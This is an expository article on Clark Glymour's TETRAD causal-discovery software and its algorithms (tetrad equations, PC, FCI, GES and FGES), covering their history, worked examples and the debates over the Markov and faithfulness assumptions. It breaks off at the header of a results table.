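# Clark Glymour and the TETRAD Software for Discovering Causes from Data

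## How TETRAD began: finding hidden causes from patterns of correlation

TETRAD is a free computer program that searches statistical data for the causal structures that could have produced them. A user supplies measurements of a set of variables, or only a table of their correlations, along with anything already known about the causes, such as that an exam result cannot affect schooling years earlier. The program returns one or more diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. It often returns several because quite different causal structures can produce the same patterns in data. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, began the project at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1980s with his student Richard Scheines. Peter Spirtes and Kevin Kelly joined them, and the work moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where Joseph Ramsey later became one of the main developers.

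Glymour had earlier written at length about confirmation, or how evidence supports a theory, in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. Confirmation starts from a theory that someone has already thought of. Glymour argued in *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), a reply to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, that this is a serious limitation in the social sciences. A causal model that passes a statistical test may still be false, since many other models would pass the same test, and the standard methods gave researchers no way to find them. According to Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Aid in the Development of Causal Models* (1990), there are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to arrange causal arrows among 12 variables without loops, and about 7 × 10¹⁹ even when the time order of the variables is known.

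Searching such a space requires some idea of what a good explanation looks like, and Glymour could draw on the history of science for one. Kepler's main argument for Copernicus over Ptolemy was that Ptolemy's theory fits certain regularities only if its adjustable quantities happen to take particular values, while Copernicus's theory implies those regularities whatever the values are. Glymour and Spirtes (1988), in *Latent Variables, Causal Models and Overidentifying Constraints*, found the same reasoning in Arthur Eddington's case for general relativity. They proposed applying it to social data by preferring the causal model that implies the observed pattern without tuning.

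The first attempts were on paper. Scheines recalled in *Computation and Causation* that he would bring Glymour a conjecture two or three times a week, and Glymour would answer with a complicated counterexample. They would then work through the counterexample several times, getting a different answer each time. Glymour eventually suggested that Scheines write a program to do the calculations, so Scheines bought a book on Pascal. Kelly later coded the general case in LISP, and by 1984 the group had an automatic procedure for correcting a causal model.

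### Causal graphs and linear models

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y, relative to the variables shown. It is acyclic if no chain of arrows returns to its start. A linear model adds the strength of each effect, which the graph doesn't show. It sets each variable equal to a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term, which stands for all the causes left out. In one of Scheines's illustrations, a child's IQ equals 100, minus 0.273 for each unit of lead exposure, plus 1.0 for each point on a scale of socioeconomic status, plus error. Some of the causes may be latent variables, meaning variables that are not in the data, often because nobody measured them.

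Two statistical ideas, correlation and conditional independence, connect graphs to data. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about Y by learning X. In linear models with normally distributed variables, this means that the partial correlation between X and Y, which is their correlation when Z is held constant, is zero.

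If X causes Y and Y causes Z in a chain, X → Y → Z, the correlation between X and Z must equal the correlation between X and Y times the correlation between Y and Z, however strong the two effects are. Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock derived equations of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s. If the equation fails in the data, researchers can reject the chain without running an experiment. If it holds, the chain is still only one candidate, because the reversed chain Z → Y → X implies the same equation.

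### Spearman's tetrad equations

The program's name comes from an older equation of the same sort. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman argued that a single general intelligence lay behind people's scores on different mental tests. Suppose one latent cause L influences four test scores, and nothing else connects them:

X₁ = a₁L + e₁, X₂ = a₂L + e₂, X₃ = a₃L + e₃, X₄ = a₄L + e₄

Here the a's are the loadings, the strengths of L's effects, and the errors are independent of L and of one another. Scale L and the scores to variance 1. Since L is the only link between any two scores, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so r₁₂ = a₁a₂, r₃₄ = a₃a₄, and so on. Now multiply the correlations in pairs so that each product uses all four scores once. Each product contains the same four loadings, and therefore

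r₁₂·r₃₄ = r₁₃·r₂₄ = r₁₄·r₂₃

These are the tetrad equations. They hold for any loadings and do not contain L, so a researcher can test them using only measured correlations.

With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all three products equal 0.3024. Now suppose the errors of X₁ and X₂ are correlated, perhaps because the two tests share a format, and this raises r₁₂ from 0.72 to 0.80. The other five correlations stay the same.

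| Product | One latent cause only | Errors of X₁ and X₂ also correlated |
|---|---|---|
| r₁₂·r₃₄ | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.80 × 0.42 = 0.336 |
| r₁₃·r₂₄ | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 |
| r₁₄·r₂₃ | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 |

One equation holds and the others fail, which points to an extra connection but doesn't settle which one. In *The TETRAD Project*, Scheines, Spirtes and colleagues say that correlated errors may mean that one error influences the other, that a further latent variable influences both, or both. A direct arrow from X₁ to X₂ also breaks the same equations. In the algebra that Spirtes and Glymour gave the Navy in 1990, such an arrow makes the products differ by the arrow's strength times the loadings of X₃ and X₄ times the variances of L and of X₁'s error. An arrow of strength 0.42 reproduces all six correlations in the example exactly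 if L's direct effect on X₂ drops from 0.8 to 0.42. So does an arrow from X₂ to X₁ of strength 0.22, if L's direct effect on X₁ drops to 0.72. With suitable loadings, even a link between X₃ and X₄ would work, because r₃₄ is in the same product as r₁₂.

More variables can break such ties. Glymour and Spirtes discuss a survey in which 978 people answered the same four questions about political influence in 1956 and again in 1960. In the model, one latent attitude lies behind each year's answers. TETRAD could distinguish an added common cause of two answers from a direct arrow between them. An arrow from a 1956 answer to a 1960 answer also transmits the influence of the 1956 attitude, so it violates tetrad equations that would still hold if only the two answers' errors were correlated. The program's results favoured extra common causes for two of the repeated questions, as the survey's original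 analysts had concluded after much discussion.

The equations can also show that a latent variable is needed. Glymour and Spirtes analyzed the Scholastic Aptitude Test scores of 799 schoolgirls tested in grades 5, 7, 9 and 11. Two of the three tetrad equations failed badly. The third, r₅,₉·r₇,₁₁ = r₅,₁₁·r₇,₉, held well, with a p-value of 0.758 (the probability of a difference between the two sides at least that large in a sample if the equation is true of the population). A chain in which each score causes the next implies the third equation, but it also implies that several partial correlations are zero, and none was close to zero. A single fixed ability behind all four scores implies all three equations, but two of them failed. A latent ability that changes from one test to the next fits the data.

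### The search of 1987

In 1987 the group published its program with a book, *Discovering Causal Structure*, by Glymour, Scheines and Spirtes with Kelly. The main technical advance was a general method, which Spearman's followers had never had, for computing from the graph alone which tetrad equations a linear model implies. The method uses treks. A trek between two variables is either a path of arrows from one to the other or a pair of such paths from a common source, one leading to each variable. Roughly, a tetrad equation follows from the graph when the relevant treks all pass through one variable, as they do through L in Spearman's model.

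The search begins with the researcher's existing model. The program computes every tetrad equation the model implies and tests each against the data. If some fail, the model must be changed so that it no longer implies them. Adding an arrow can remove equations from the implied set but never add any, so the program looks for additions that remove failed equations while keeping all those that passed. If several additions qualify, it repeats the process on each resulting model. A branch of the search ends when no addition can remove a failed equation without losing one that passed. If a more complicated model has the same implications as a simpler one, the program reports only the simpler one.

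In the four-score example, the program would start from the single latent cause, find that r₁₃·r₂₄ = r₁₄·r₂₃ passes and the others fail, and try the possible links. It would reject a link between X₁ and X₃, because the model would then no longer imply the equation that passed. It would keep links between X₁ and X₂, or between X₃ and X₄, as candidates.

The standard packages of the time, LISREL and EQS, also revised a failing model step by step. At each step they added the one connection expected to improve overall fit the most, and if two tied, they picked one arbitrarily. Following both would have taken too much computation, because LISREL had to re-estimate all the numerical strengths at every step. EQS skipped some of that work but still followed a single path. TETRAD needed no such estimates during its search, so it could branch and follow more than one path. Glymour, who summed this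 up as "Branching, not Being", thought it was what mattered most.

In most of the book's applications, the method found better-fitting alternatives to published models. This is encouraging but proves little, since nobody knew the true structure. Glymour counts one application that independent facts confirmed. From the correlations alone, the method predicted the order in which interviewers had asked several questions in a well-known survey, though Glymour adds, "Perhaps we were lucky."

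### The simulation contest with EQS and LISREL

Simulated data avoid this problem because researchers know the model that generated them. In *Simulation Studies of the Reliability of Computer-Aided Model Specification*, Spirtes, Scheines and Glymour (1990) generated 360 data sets from nine linear models with latent variables. Each model produced 20 samples of 200 cases and 20 of 2,000. They mostly drew the effect strengths at random. Each program received the data and the true model with some connections deleted, and had to restore them.

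The program tested was TETRAD II, a fully automatic successor to the 1987 program. The earlier program left users to decide how to balance the equations a model explained against those it wrongly implied, while TETRAD II used a score. For each implied equation that passes its test, the program adds the equation's p-value to the score. For each one that fails, it subtracts a chosen weight times one minus the p-value. If models tie, it prefers the one with fewer arrows. No extension of a model can score higher than the positive part of that model's score, so the program can discard whole branches of the search without exploring them.

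Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, their 1993 book, give the results in these percentages:

| Cases per sample | LISREL correct | EQS correct | TETRAD II's set contains the true model | One member of the set, drawn at random, is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 95.0 | 42.3 |
| 200 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 52.2 | 30.2 |

Glymour later summarized the results by saying that the standard searches found the true model in 11 to 13% of cases, that TETRAD's sets of models contained it in more than 90%, and that a model picked at random from a set was correct in more than 40%. The last two figures hold only for the samples of 2,000, and the standard searches' success rates in the original results had a wider range, from 10.0 to 18.8%.

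The 95% and 18.8% figures are not directly comparable, because LISREL suggested only one model, while TETRAD II got credit if the true model was anywhere on its list. In the large samples, the average list ranged from a single model for one structure to more than 11 for another. As Spirtes and colleagues themselves point out, a program that listed a million models would score well on this measure but be useless. The random draw is the fairer comparison, and there TETRAD II still did more than twice as well as either rival with 2,000 cases.

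Some of the gap comes from branching. On one of the nine models, following up ties would have raised LISREL's score from 3 correct out of 20 to 16. On another, it would have changed little. LISREL failed on all 20 large samples, partly because its numerical estimation broke down, while TETRAD II succeeded on all 20.

Peter Bentler, who wrote EQS, was not persuaded. He and Chou objected in *Model Search With TETRAD II and EQS* (1990) that nobody recommends running EQS blind in this way, that three of the nine models have exact equivalents which EQS or LISREL may have found, and that comparing TETRAD II's list of models with a single answer is unfair. The random draw largely answers the last objection, and it helps with the equivalents too, since TETRAD II is also penalized when its list contains them. The first objection stands, because a researcher using EQS with judgment might do much better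 than EQS left to itself, and the study provides no evidence on that. The study also gave every program a starting model that was correct but incomplete, and social scientists can rarely count on having a correct one.

### Pearl's book and TETRAD II

Tetrad equations suit linear models with latent variables, and the search needed a model to start from. The 1987 program could also compute partial correlations, and these were useful even though it could hold only one variable constant. Two sociologists, Timberlake and Williams, had concluded from a regression on 72 countries that foreign investment promotes political exclusion, although the raw correlation between the two was negative. Glymour and Spirtes noticed that when energy use was held constant, investment and exclusion were uncorrelated, and that when exclusion was held constant, energy use and the absence of civil liberties were uncorrelated.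 Both facts follow from a graph in which energy use affects investment and exclusion, exclusion affects civil liberties, and investment affects nothing. Glymour and Spirtes claimed only that this graph explained the data better than the regression did, not that it was true.

To do this for any number of variables, the group needed a general rule, which they found in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's rule, d-separation, determines whether any given acyclic graph implies any given statement of conditional independence, and it does not require linear effects. Glymour dates their reading of the book to 1989, when "the lights came on", while Scheines says they discovered Pearl's work in 1988. By Glymour's account, Pearl at that time rejected a causal reading of his graphs. The Pittsburgh group had been working with linear causal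 models and read the graphs causally from the start. With two assumptions linking causes to probabilities, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, they could now build a graph from independence tests without an initial model, and they published a first procedure for doing so in 1990.

By the mid-1990s TETRAD II was a commercial package built around this idea. Glymour (1995) describes its parts in *Available Technology for Discovering Causal Models, Building Bayes Nets, and Selecting Predictors*. One of them, BUILD, constructs causal graphs from data and the user's background knowledge, and the user can allow latent variables or rule them out. The Navy had sent the group data on trainee air traffic controllers, including an overall qualification score and seven separate tests, and said that all seven tests went into the overall score. BUILD picked out three, which turned out to be the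 right ones; the Navy's information was wrong. An ordinary regression had given significant weight to all but two of the variables.

ESTIMATE calculated the probabilities for a graph of discrete variables, and UPDATE used them for prediction, so a doctor could enter a new patient's known symptoms and get revised probabilities for the other variables. MONTE generated artificial data from a model the user chose, so the user could check how well a search performed before trusting it. The package did not screen data for outliers or estimate the strengths of effects in linear models, though it could write input files for other programs, EQS and LISREL.

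PURIFY and MIMbuild carry on the original tetrad work. They are for questionnaires and test batteries in which each group of questions is supposed to measure one latent trait, and the researcher wants to know how the traits affect one another. PURIFY removes questions that are affected by a second trait or that influence other questions. MIMbuild uses the remaining questions to search for causal connections among the traits. In a simulation with 32 indicators, 11 of them contaminated, Spirtes and colleagues found that the procedure got every independence relation it checked among the latent variables right in 65% of samples of 100 cases, 95% of samples of 500 and all samples of 2,000. On real questionnaire data, an earlier method, which first used EQS to estimate the correlations among the latent variables, had found no causal connections among 15 traits of Navy recruiters. Spirtes and colleagues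 did not believe that result and attributed it mainly to data so far from a normal distribution that the independence tests were invalid.

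## Inferring causes from independence tests: the PC and FCI algorithms

Pearl's rule let the Carnegie Mellon group derive the independences that a causal graph implies. A search has to infer a graph from independences in data, which requires assumptions linking the two. Spirtes and colleagues state these assumptions for a set of variables that includes every common cause of two or more of its members.

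Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects, given its direct causes. In the graph X → Z ← Y, Z → W, for example, X might be smoking, Y a genetic variant, Z lung damage and W breathlessness. X and Y have no causes in the graph and do not affect each other, so the condition implies that they are independent. It also implies that W is independent of X and Y given Z. If we already know how damaged someone's lungs are, knowing whether they smoke does not help us predict whether they are breathless.

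Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every conditional independence in the population follows from the causal Markov condition applied to the graph. This rules out effects that happen to cancel. In an example from Scheines and colleagues, a tax rate affects revenue directly, with strength β₁, and also through the economy, with strength β₂β₃. If β₁ = −β₂β₃, the tax rate and revenue are uncorrelated even though one causes the other. The forerunner of faithfulness was the group's preference for models that imply the observed pattern without tuned parameters, which the 1987 book called Spearman's principle.

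### Colliders, d-separation and equivalence classes

In the four-variable graph, Z is a collider, because the arrows from X and Y meet there. Independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is known. In Pearl's example, a car needs both a charged battery and fuel to start. The two conditions are independent, but if the car won't start and the battery turns out to be fine, the tank is more likely to be empty.

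For example, suppose all four variables have variance 1, X and Y each affect Z with strength 0.6, and Z affects W with strength 0.5. X and Y are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation is −0.56 given the collider Z, and −0.10 given W, which is only an effect of Z. By contrast, X and W have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but their partial correlation given Z is zero.

Pearl's d-separation rule covers all such cases. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set of variables whose values we know blocks the path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. The set d-separates the two variables if it blocks every path between them. Pearl, Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma proved that d-separation gives exactly the independences that follow from the Markov condition. If faithfulness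 also holds, two variables are independent given a set if and only if the set d-separates them.

Different graphs can have the same d-separations. The chain X → Z → W, the reversed chain X ← Z ← W and the common cause X ← Z → W all imply that X and W are independent given Z, and they imply no other independence. They form an equivalence class, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. Without latent variables, two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other.

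### PC on four variables

The group's first procedure, from 1990, tested whether each pair of variables was independent given every subset of the others. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, and many of the tests are infeasible in practice. With 37 variables of three values each, testing one pair given all the rest divides the data among 3³⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, combinations of values. PC, published in 1991, avoids most of these tests. If two variables are not adjacent in the true graph, the direct causes of one of them d-separate the pair. PC therefore conditions only on variables that are still joined to one member of the pair, and it tries small sets first.

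PC starts with every pair joined. If its tests give the right answers for the four-variable graph, it proceeds as follows.

| Variables held constant | Independences found | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | X and Y | X–Z, X–W, Y–Z, Y–W, Z–W |
| One | X and W given Z; Y and W given Z | X–Z, Y–Z, Z–W |
| Two | None | X–Z, Y–Z, Z–W |

Each time PC removes an edge, it records the set of variables it held constant to make the pair independent. It then checks every unshielded triple. X and Y were independent with nothing held constant, so Z is not in their recorded set. If Z were a link in a chain between them, or their common cause, they would have been dependent until Z was held constant. Z must therefore be a collider, and PC draws X → Z ← Y. The recorded set for X and W does contain Z, so Z is not a collider between those two. Since an arrow already runs from X into Z, the edge between Z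 and W must point away from Z. PC draws Z → W, which completes the graph. It inferred the direction of this last arrow from the data alone, with no information about time.

Without data on the second cause, Y, PC would remove the edge between X and W, find no collider, and leave X – Z – W without arrows.

A mistake in one test can cause later mistakes. In a sample of 40 cases, a test at the usual 5% level misses a correlation of 0.3 about half the time. If the test misses the correlation between X and W, PC removes the edge between them at the first stage and records an empty separating set. Because Z is not in that set, PC later concludes that Z is a collider between X and W and draws W → Z, the reverse of the true direction. Spirtes and colleagues found PC much more reliable at finding edges than at directing them. In their simulations with 50 sparsely connected variables and 500 cases,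 PC added a false edge less than once per thousand opportunities and missed about 10% of the real ones. These simulations met all the statistical assumptions and excluded effects close to zero.

### FCI and latent causes

PC also assumes that there are no latent common causes, which few researchers working with observational data can guarantee. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops this assumption. It outputs a partial ancestral graph (PAG), whose edges have a mark at each end. An arrowhead at a variable means that that variable does not cause the one at the other end. A tail means that it does, perhaps through other variables. A circle means that some graphs in the equivalence class have a tail there and others have an arrowhead. In *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) also interpret a line with two tails as selection bias, meaning that both variables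 influenced which cases entered the data.

| Edge | What holds in every graph of the class |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a latent cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, share a latent cause with it, or both |
| A o–o B | They are connected, but the direction and any latent cause are open |
| A — B | Both influenced selection into the data |

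On the same four variables, FCI begins with PC's tests and keeps the same three edges, marking both ends of each with a circle. Z is again a collider, so FCI draws X o→ Z ←o Y. It keeps the circles at X and Y because a latent common cause of X and Z would produce the same independences as an arrow from X to Z. FCI therefore doesn't conclude that X causes Z, as PC would.

FCI does establish Z → W. If W caused Z, or if some latent variable L caused both, then Z would be a collider on a path from X to W, as in X → Z ← L → W. Holding Z constant would open that path and make X and W dependent, but the tests found them independent given Z. This excludes a latent common cause of Z and W even if Z also causes W. Not every arrow in a PAG rules out a latent common cause. FCI can rule one out here because X and Y were also measured. With Z and W alone, it would return Z o–o W. Spirtes and colleagues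 therefore advise anyone who wants to know whether one variable causes another to measure possible causes of the first as well.

Sometimes the independences show that a latent variable exists. Suppose that among A, B, C and D, the pairs A and C, A and D, and B and D are each uncorrelated, and the only other independences are those that follow from these. No acyclic graph over only these four variables fits. FCI returns A o→ B ↔ C ←o D, where the double-headed arrow means that something unmeasured causes both B and C.

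When there are latent variables, two variables may be independent only given a set that includes a variable adjacent to neither of them. PC never tests such sets, so FCI runs a second round of tests. After provisionally marking the colliders, it collects a Possible-D-SEP set for each variable. This set contains every variable reachable from it by a path on which each intermediate variable is a collider, or might be one because it forms a triangle with its neighbours on the path. FCI retests each pair of variables still joined by an edge, conditioning on subsets of these sets. It then erases the provisional marks and orients the edges again. In the four-variable example the extra tests remove no edges, since all three are real. In larger problems the second round adds considerably to the number of tests, and so to the chance that one gives a wrong result.

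FCI also has some new orientation rules. Suppose A and D are not adjacent, and a path runs A, B, C, D, where B is a collider on the path and a cause of D. PC's rule for unshielded triples does not apply to C, because its neighbors B and D are adjacent. FCI instead checks the set that separated A from D. If the set contains C, FCI draws C → D; if not, C is a collider and FCI draws B ↔ C ↔ D. The same reasoning works on longer paths of this kind, called discriminating paths. In 1993 the group had proved that FCI's conclusions were correct but did not know whether it drew every conclusion the independences allowed. Jiji Zhang, a former student at Carnegie Mellon, later added rules that made it complete.

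### Cartwright's factory and the Markov condition

Spirtes and colleagues proved that the Markov condition holds in any acyclic system in which causes, including unmeasured ones, fully determine their effects, as long as the unmeasured causes are independent of one another. Many apparent exceptions come from leaving something out. In a 1903 example from the statistician Udny Yule, a trait that is not inherited occurs in half of the fathers and half of the sons, but in a tenth of the mothers and a tenth of the daughters. If we pool the father-son and mother-daughter records, 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it, compared with 30% of all the children, because the pooled records leave out sex, the common cause.

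Quantum mechanics seems to provide a real exception, because no local common cause can explain the correlations between some pairs of distant particles. Spirtes and colleagues accept this, but reply that people still use classical physics to compute orbits. They ask critics for an example of failure in larger systems.

Nancy Cartwright, in passages that Glymour quotes, offered a counterexample to the Markov condition. A city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from one of two factories. The process at one of them, Cheap-but-Dirty, involves genuine chance. On any given day it yields the chemical with probability 0.8, and whenever it does, it also emits a pollutant. On days when the city uses this factory, the chemical, the pollutant, and the two together therefore each have probability 0.8. If the common cause screened off its two effects from each other, as the Markov condition requires,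 they would be independent on those days, and the probability of both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The company uses the condition in its defence. It argues that the factory cannot be causing the pollution, because the chemical and pollutant are not independent when the factory is used, and that the sewage plant's use of the chemical must be to blame. Cartwright concluded that "where causes act probabilistically, screening off is not valid".

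Glymour replied that the company's story contradicts itself. If using the chemical caused the pollution, it would not matter which factory had supplied it, but in the example it does. This answers the company's excuse but does not remove the gap between 0.8 and 0.64. Glymour's better reply is that the factory does not exist. One could "refute" relativity just as easily by imagining something that accelerates past the speed of light. For Glymour, the condition is a very general empirical regularity, like the fact that rabbits don't have opposable thumbs. An exception is conceivable, but it would be a mistake to count on finding one.

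I think that answers Cartwright's claim about causation in general better than it answers the practical worry.

In a real factory, some feature of the day's reaction would presumably determine both products, and recording it would restore the independence, but researchers seldom have such a record. With data on only the factory, the chemical and the pollutant, PC would keep an edge between the last two, as if one caused the other, while FCI would allow for a latent common cause. If the process were as random as Cartwright stipulates, no such cause would exist, and neither program could describe the situation correctly.

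### Payments to released prisoners and faithfulness

The dispute over faithfulness began with an experiment, the Transitional Aid Research Project (TARP). Officials in Texas and Georgia gave randomly chosen, newly released prisoners monthly payments for six months through the state unemployment commissions. After a year, rearrest rates in each state were the same with and without payments. The project's leaders nonetheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the payments had discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime, so the money itself must have prevented just enough crime to offset the increase. According to Glymour, they had no data on employment. The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned from the oversight committee in protest, holding that the payments had no effect.

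The 1987 book used Spearman's principle to side with Zeisel on the evidence, but accepted that a randomized experiment could be read in other ways. Cartwright objected that a preference for simpler explanations can't settle whether unemployment causes reoffending. That is an empirical question, and "there is no way to know short of looking." If unemployment does cause reoffending, the equal rearrest rates show that the money prevents crime.

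Glymour replied that the group's methods in effect give exact cancellation zero prior probability, and that he could not see how inquiry would proceed otherwise. Without that assumption, anyone could explain away any observed association, or the absence of one, by postulating an unobserved cause of exactly the right strength. This would affect even experiments, since treatment and control groups in social experiments almost always differ in something besides the treatment.

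Employment records would have helped only partly. If the two effects cancelled, payments and rearrest would be unrelated overall but related among people with the same work record. The same pattern would appear if payments and crime each reduced employment and payments had no effect on crime. PC would return the second explanation because it is the faithful one. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether people lost work before or after they offended.

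A theorem supports Glymour's position. In a linear model, exact cancellation requires the effect strengths to satisfy an equation, such as β₁ = −β₂β₃ in the tax example. The values that satisfy it form a surface with no volume in the space of possible values, so faithfulness has probability one under any smooth probability distribution over the strengths. Christopher Meek extended the result to variables with finitely many values. Scheines and colleagues warn against assuming faithfulness where some variables are exact functions of others, or where the strengths are constrained to be equal. The theorem also covers only exact cancellation, and near-cancellation would also produce equal rearrest rates in a sample.

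### Near-cancellation and sample size

Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and a colleague, half of them from the TETRAD group, showed how much this matters in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003). In one example, smoking affects a disease with strength 0.72, while an unmeasured factor affects smoking with strength 0.9 and the disease with strength −0.8. The covariance of smoking and disease is therefore 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0. If −0.8 is changed to −0.79, the distribution is faithful, but the correlation is only 0.009. A test at the 5% level would need about 47,000 people for an even chance of detecting it. In most smaller samples, a search would wrongly indicate that smoking does not cause the disease.

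More data would solve this case, but other strengths come even closer to cancelling exactly. PC and FCI are pointwise consistent, which means that for any one faithful distribution, the probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows. How large the sample must be depends on the distribution, which the researcher doesn't know. Uniform consistency would mean that a single sample size keeps the probability of error below a chosen limit for every distribution the assumptions allow, at least when the effect is not tiny. Robins and colleagues proved that, when latent common causes are possible, no test of a causal effect on observational data is uniformly consistent under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions. Nor can anyone construct valid confidence intervals that shrink toward the true effect as the sample grows.

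If the order of the variables is unknown, the problem arises even without latent causes, as Robins and colleagues showed with the graph X → Z ← Y, Z → W. Suppose this graph has the strengths used earlier. In a rival graph, X and Y each affect W with strength 0.3 and Z with strength 0.549, and W affects Z with strength 0.171. The two graphs give the same correlations, to rounding, although Z has no effect on W in the rival. The rival is unfaithful, but raising the strength of W's effect on Z to 0.18 makes it faithful. The partial correlation between X and W given Z is then about −0.006, and in any ordinary sample PC will probably fail to detect it and report Z → W.

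The proof covers Bayesian tests and score-based methods as well as independence tests. Robins and colleagues note that stepwise regression has the same weakness. Randomized experiments do not have it, because randomization removes the other causes of the treatment. Knowing the order of the variables also helps a great deal if there are no latent causes, because the researcher can then test each possible arrow directly.

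One response has been to strengthen faithfulness. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang, 2012), based on work with Spirtes first presented in 2003, assumes in effect that dependences the graph does not force to be zero are not close to zero either. This restores uniform consistency. However, in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) found that such an assumption is often violated. They drew effect strengths uniformly from −1 to 1 and measured how often at least one partial correlation that should be nonzero fell within a small margin of zero. With three variables all joined to one another, six quantities must stay outside that margin, and the number grows quickly with more variables and edges. Even for 10 variables with two neighbours each on average, and a margin of only 0.01, they found the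 share of violations surprisingly large. PC needs a condition nearly this strong to be reliable, so the fact that faithfulness holds with probability one offers little protection in practice.

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, found a weaker condition that still suffices when there are no latent causes. It applies only where three variables are all joined to one another, and it requires the relevant partial correlations to be at least a fixed fraction k of the direct effect. These correlations may therefore be close to zero when the effect is weak, but not when it is strong. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) instead drops faithfulness and uses a lower standard of success, which requires only that the probability of error stay low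 under small changes to the distribution. Researchers cannot use either proposal to determine whether a particular data set contains a near-cancellation. Ramsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that near-violations of faithfulness can be common, and that small fluctuations in a sample can then add false edges to FCI's output or reverse its arrows.

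## Searching by score: fast greedy equivalence search and its successors

PC and FCI turn each independence test into a yes-or-no result, so one mistake can lead to others. A score-based search instead looks for the causal graph with the highest score. The score rises with how well a graph fits the data and falls with how complicated the graph is. The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Equivalence Search (GES). Christopher Meek worked out the basic idea in the 1990s as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and David Chickering supplied the details and the main proofs in 2002.

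### How GES adds and removes edges

For continuous data the usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = 2L − c·k·ln n

L is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the graph with its best-fitting effect strengths. The symbol k stands for the number of parameters, and n for the number of cases. The multiplier c is 1 in the standard version. Its name in TETRAD is the "penalty discount", although raising c makes the penalty heavier.

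In a linear model, giving a variable one more direct cause raises 2L by −n·ln(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation between the two variables given the direct causes already in the graph. It also adds one parameter, which lowers the score by c·ln n. With 1,000 cases, the new arrow therefore improves the score only if r exceeds about 0.08 when c = 1, or about 0.165 when c = 4. With 100 cases and c = 1, r must exceed 0.21.

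Suppose GES is given 1,000 cases from the four-variable graph in the last section, X → Z ← Y and Z → W, with the same strengths, c = 1, and correlations that exactly match the population's. GES starts with no edges. Joining Z to X or to Y would raise the score by 439 points, joining Z to W by 281, and joining W to X or to Y by 87. If GES adds X–Z first, it leaves the direction open, because X → Z and Z → X are in the same equivalence class. It then considers every way of adding one edge to any graph in that class. Making Y a second cause of Z gains 820 points, because X and Y together leave only 28% of Z's variance unexplained. Joining Y to Z without making Z a collider gains only 439. GES picks the collider because it scores higher, whereas PC would infer it from a record of separating sets. Adding Z → W then gains 281 points, and any further edge would lower the score by 7.

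When adding another edge would no longer raise the score, GES begins its backward phase and removes edges one at a time until no removal raises the score. Suppose A affects three variables with strength 0.7 each, each of the three affects D with strength 0.3, and all five variables have variance 1. D has a correlation of 0.63 with A but only 0.59 with each of the three, so GES joins A to D before it joins any of them to D. Once all three arrows into D are in place, A provides no further information about D, and the backward phase removes the edge between them.

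If there are no latent common causes and the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold, GES reaches the true equivalence class as the sample grows. In a finite sample it may miss the best-scoring graph, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Ramsey and Andrews (2017), in *A Comparison of Public Causal Search Packages on Linear, Gaussian Data*, point out that GES can run on d-separation facts instead of data and then returns the same graphs as PC. The two methods make different mistakes with real samples.

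### What FGES changed

GES was slow. One group of brain-imaging researchers gave up on it with 50 variables and 200 data points because their simulations needed so many runs. *A million variables and more* (2016), by Ramsey, Madelyn Glymour, Ruben Sanchez-Romero and Clark Glymour, describes a faster version, Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (FGES).

A graph's score is the sum of the scores for each variable given its direct causes. Adding an edge changes only a few of these scores, so FGES stores the rest instead of recomputing them, which uses more memory. It also divides the work of each step among many processors. Users can speed up the search by raising c, which makes the graph sparser but loses weaker effects.

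Users can also assume what the group calls one-edge faithfulness, under which the forward phase never adds an edge between two uncorrelated variables. This saves time but misses some real edges. Suppose A → B → C → D, where each effect has strength 0.8, and A also affects D directly with strength −0.512. The two routes cancel, since 0.8³ = 0.512, so A and D are uncorrelated and FGES never adds A → D. Without the assumption, it could find the arrow, because once C is in the graph as a cause of D, the partial correlation between A and D given C is −0.45. Ramsey and Andrews explain that with the assumption switched off, FGES completes its usual search, makes a second forward pass for such edges, and then repeats the backward phase.

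### A million variables

The group tested FGES on data simulated from random graphs. The tests used 1,000 cases, one-edge faithfulness, 120 processors, and c = 4 for the continuous data. Below, precision is the share of reported edges or arrowheads that are real, and recall is the share of real ones that FGES found.

| Variables | Edges | Data | Edge precision | Edge recall | Arrowhead precision | Arrowhead recall | Time |
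|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
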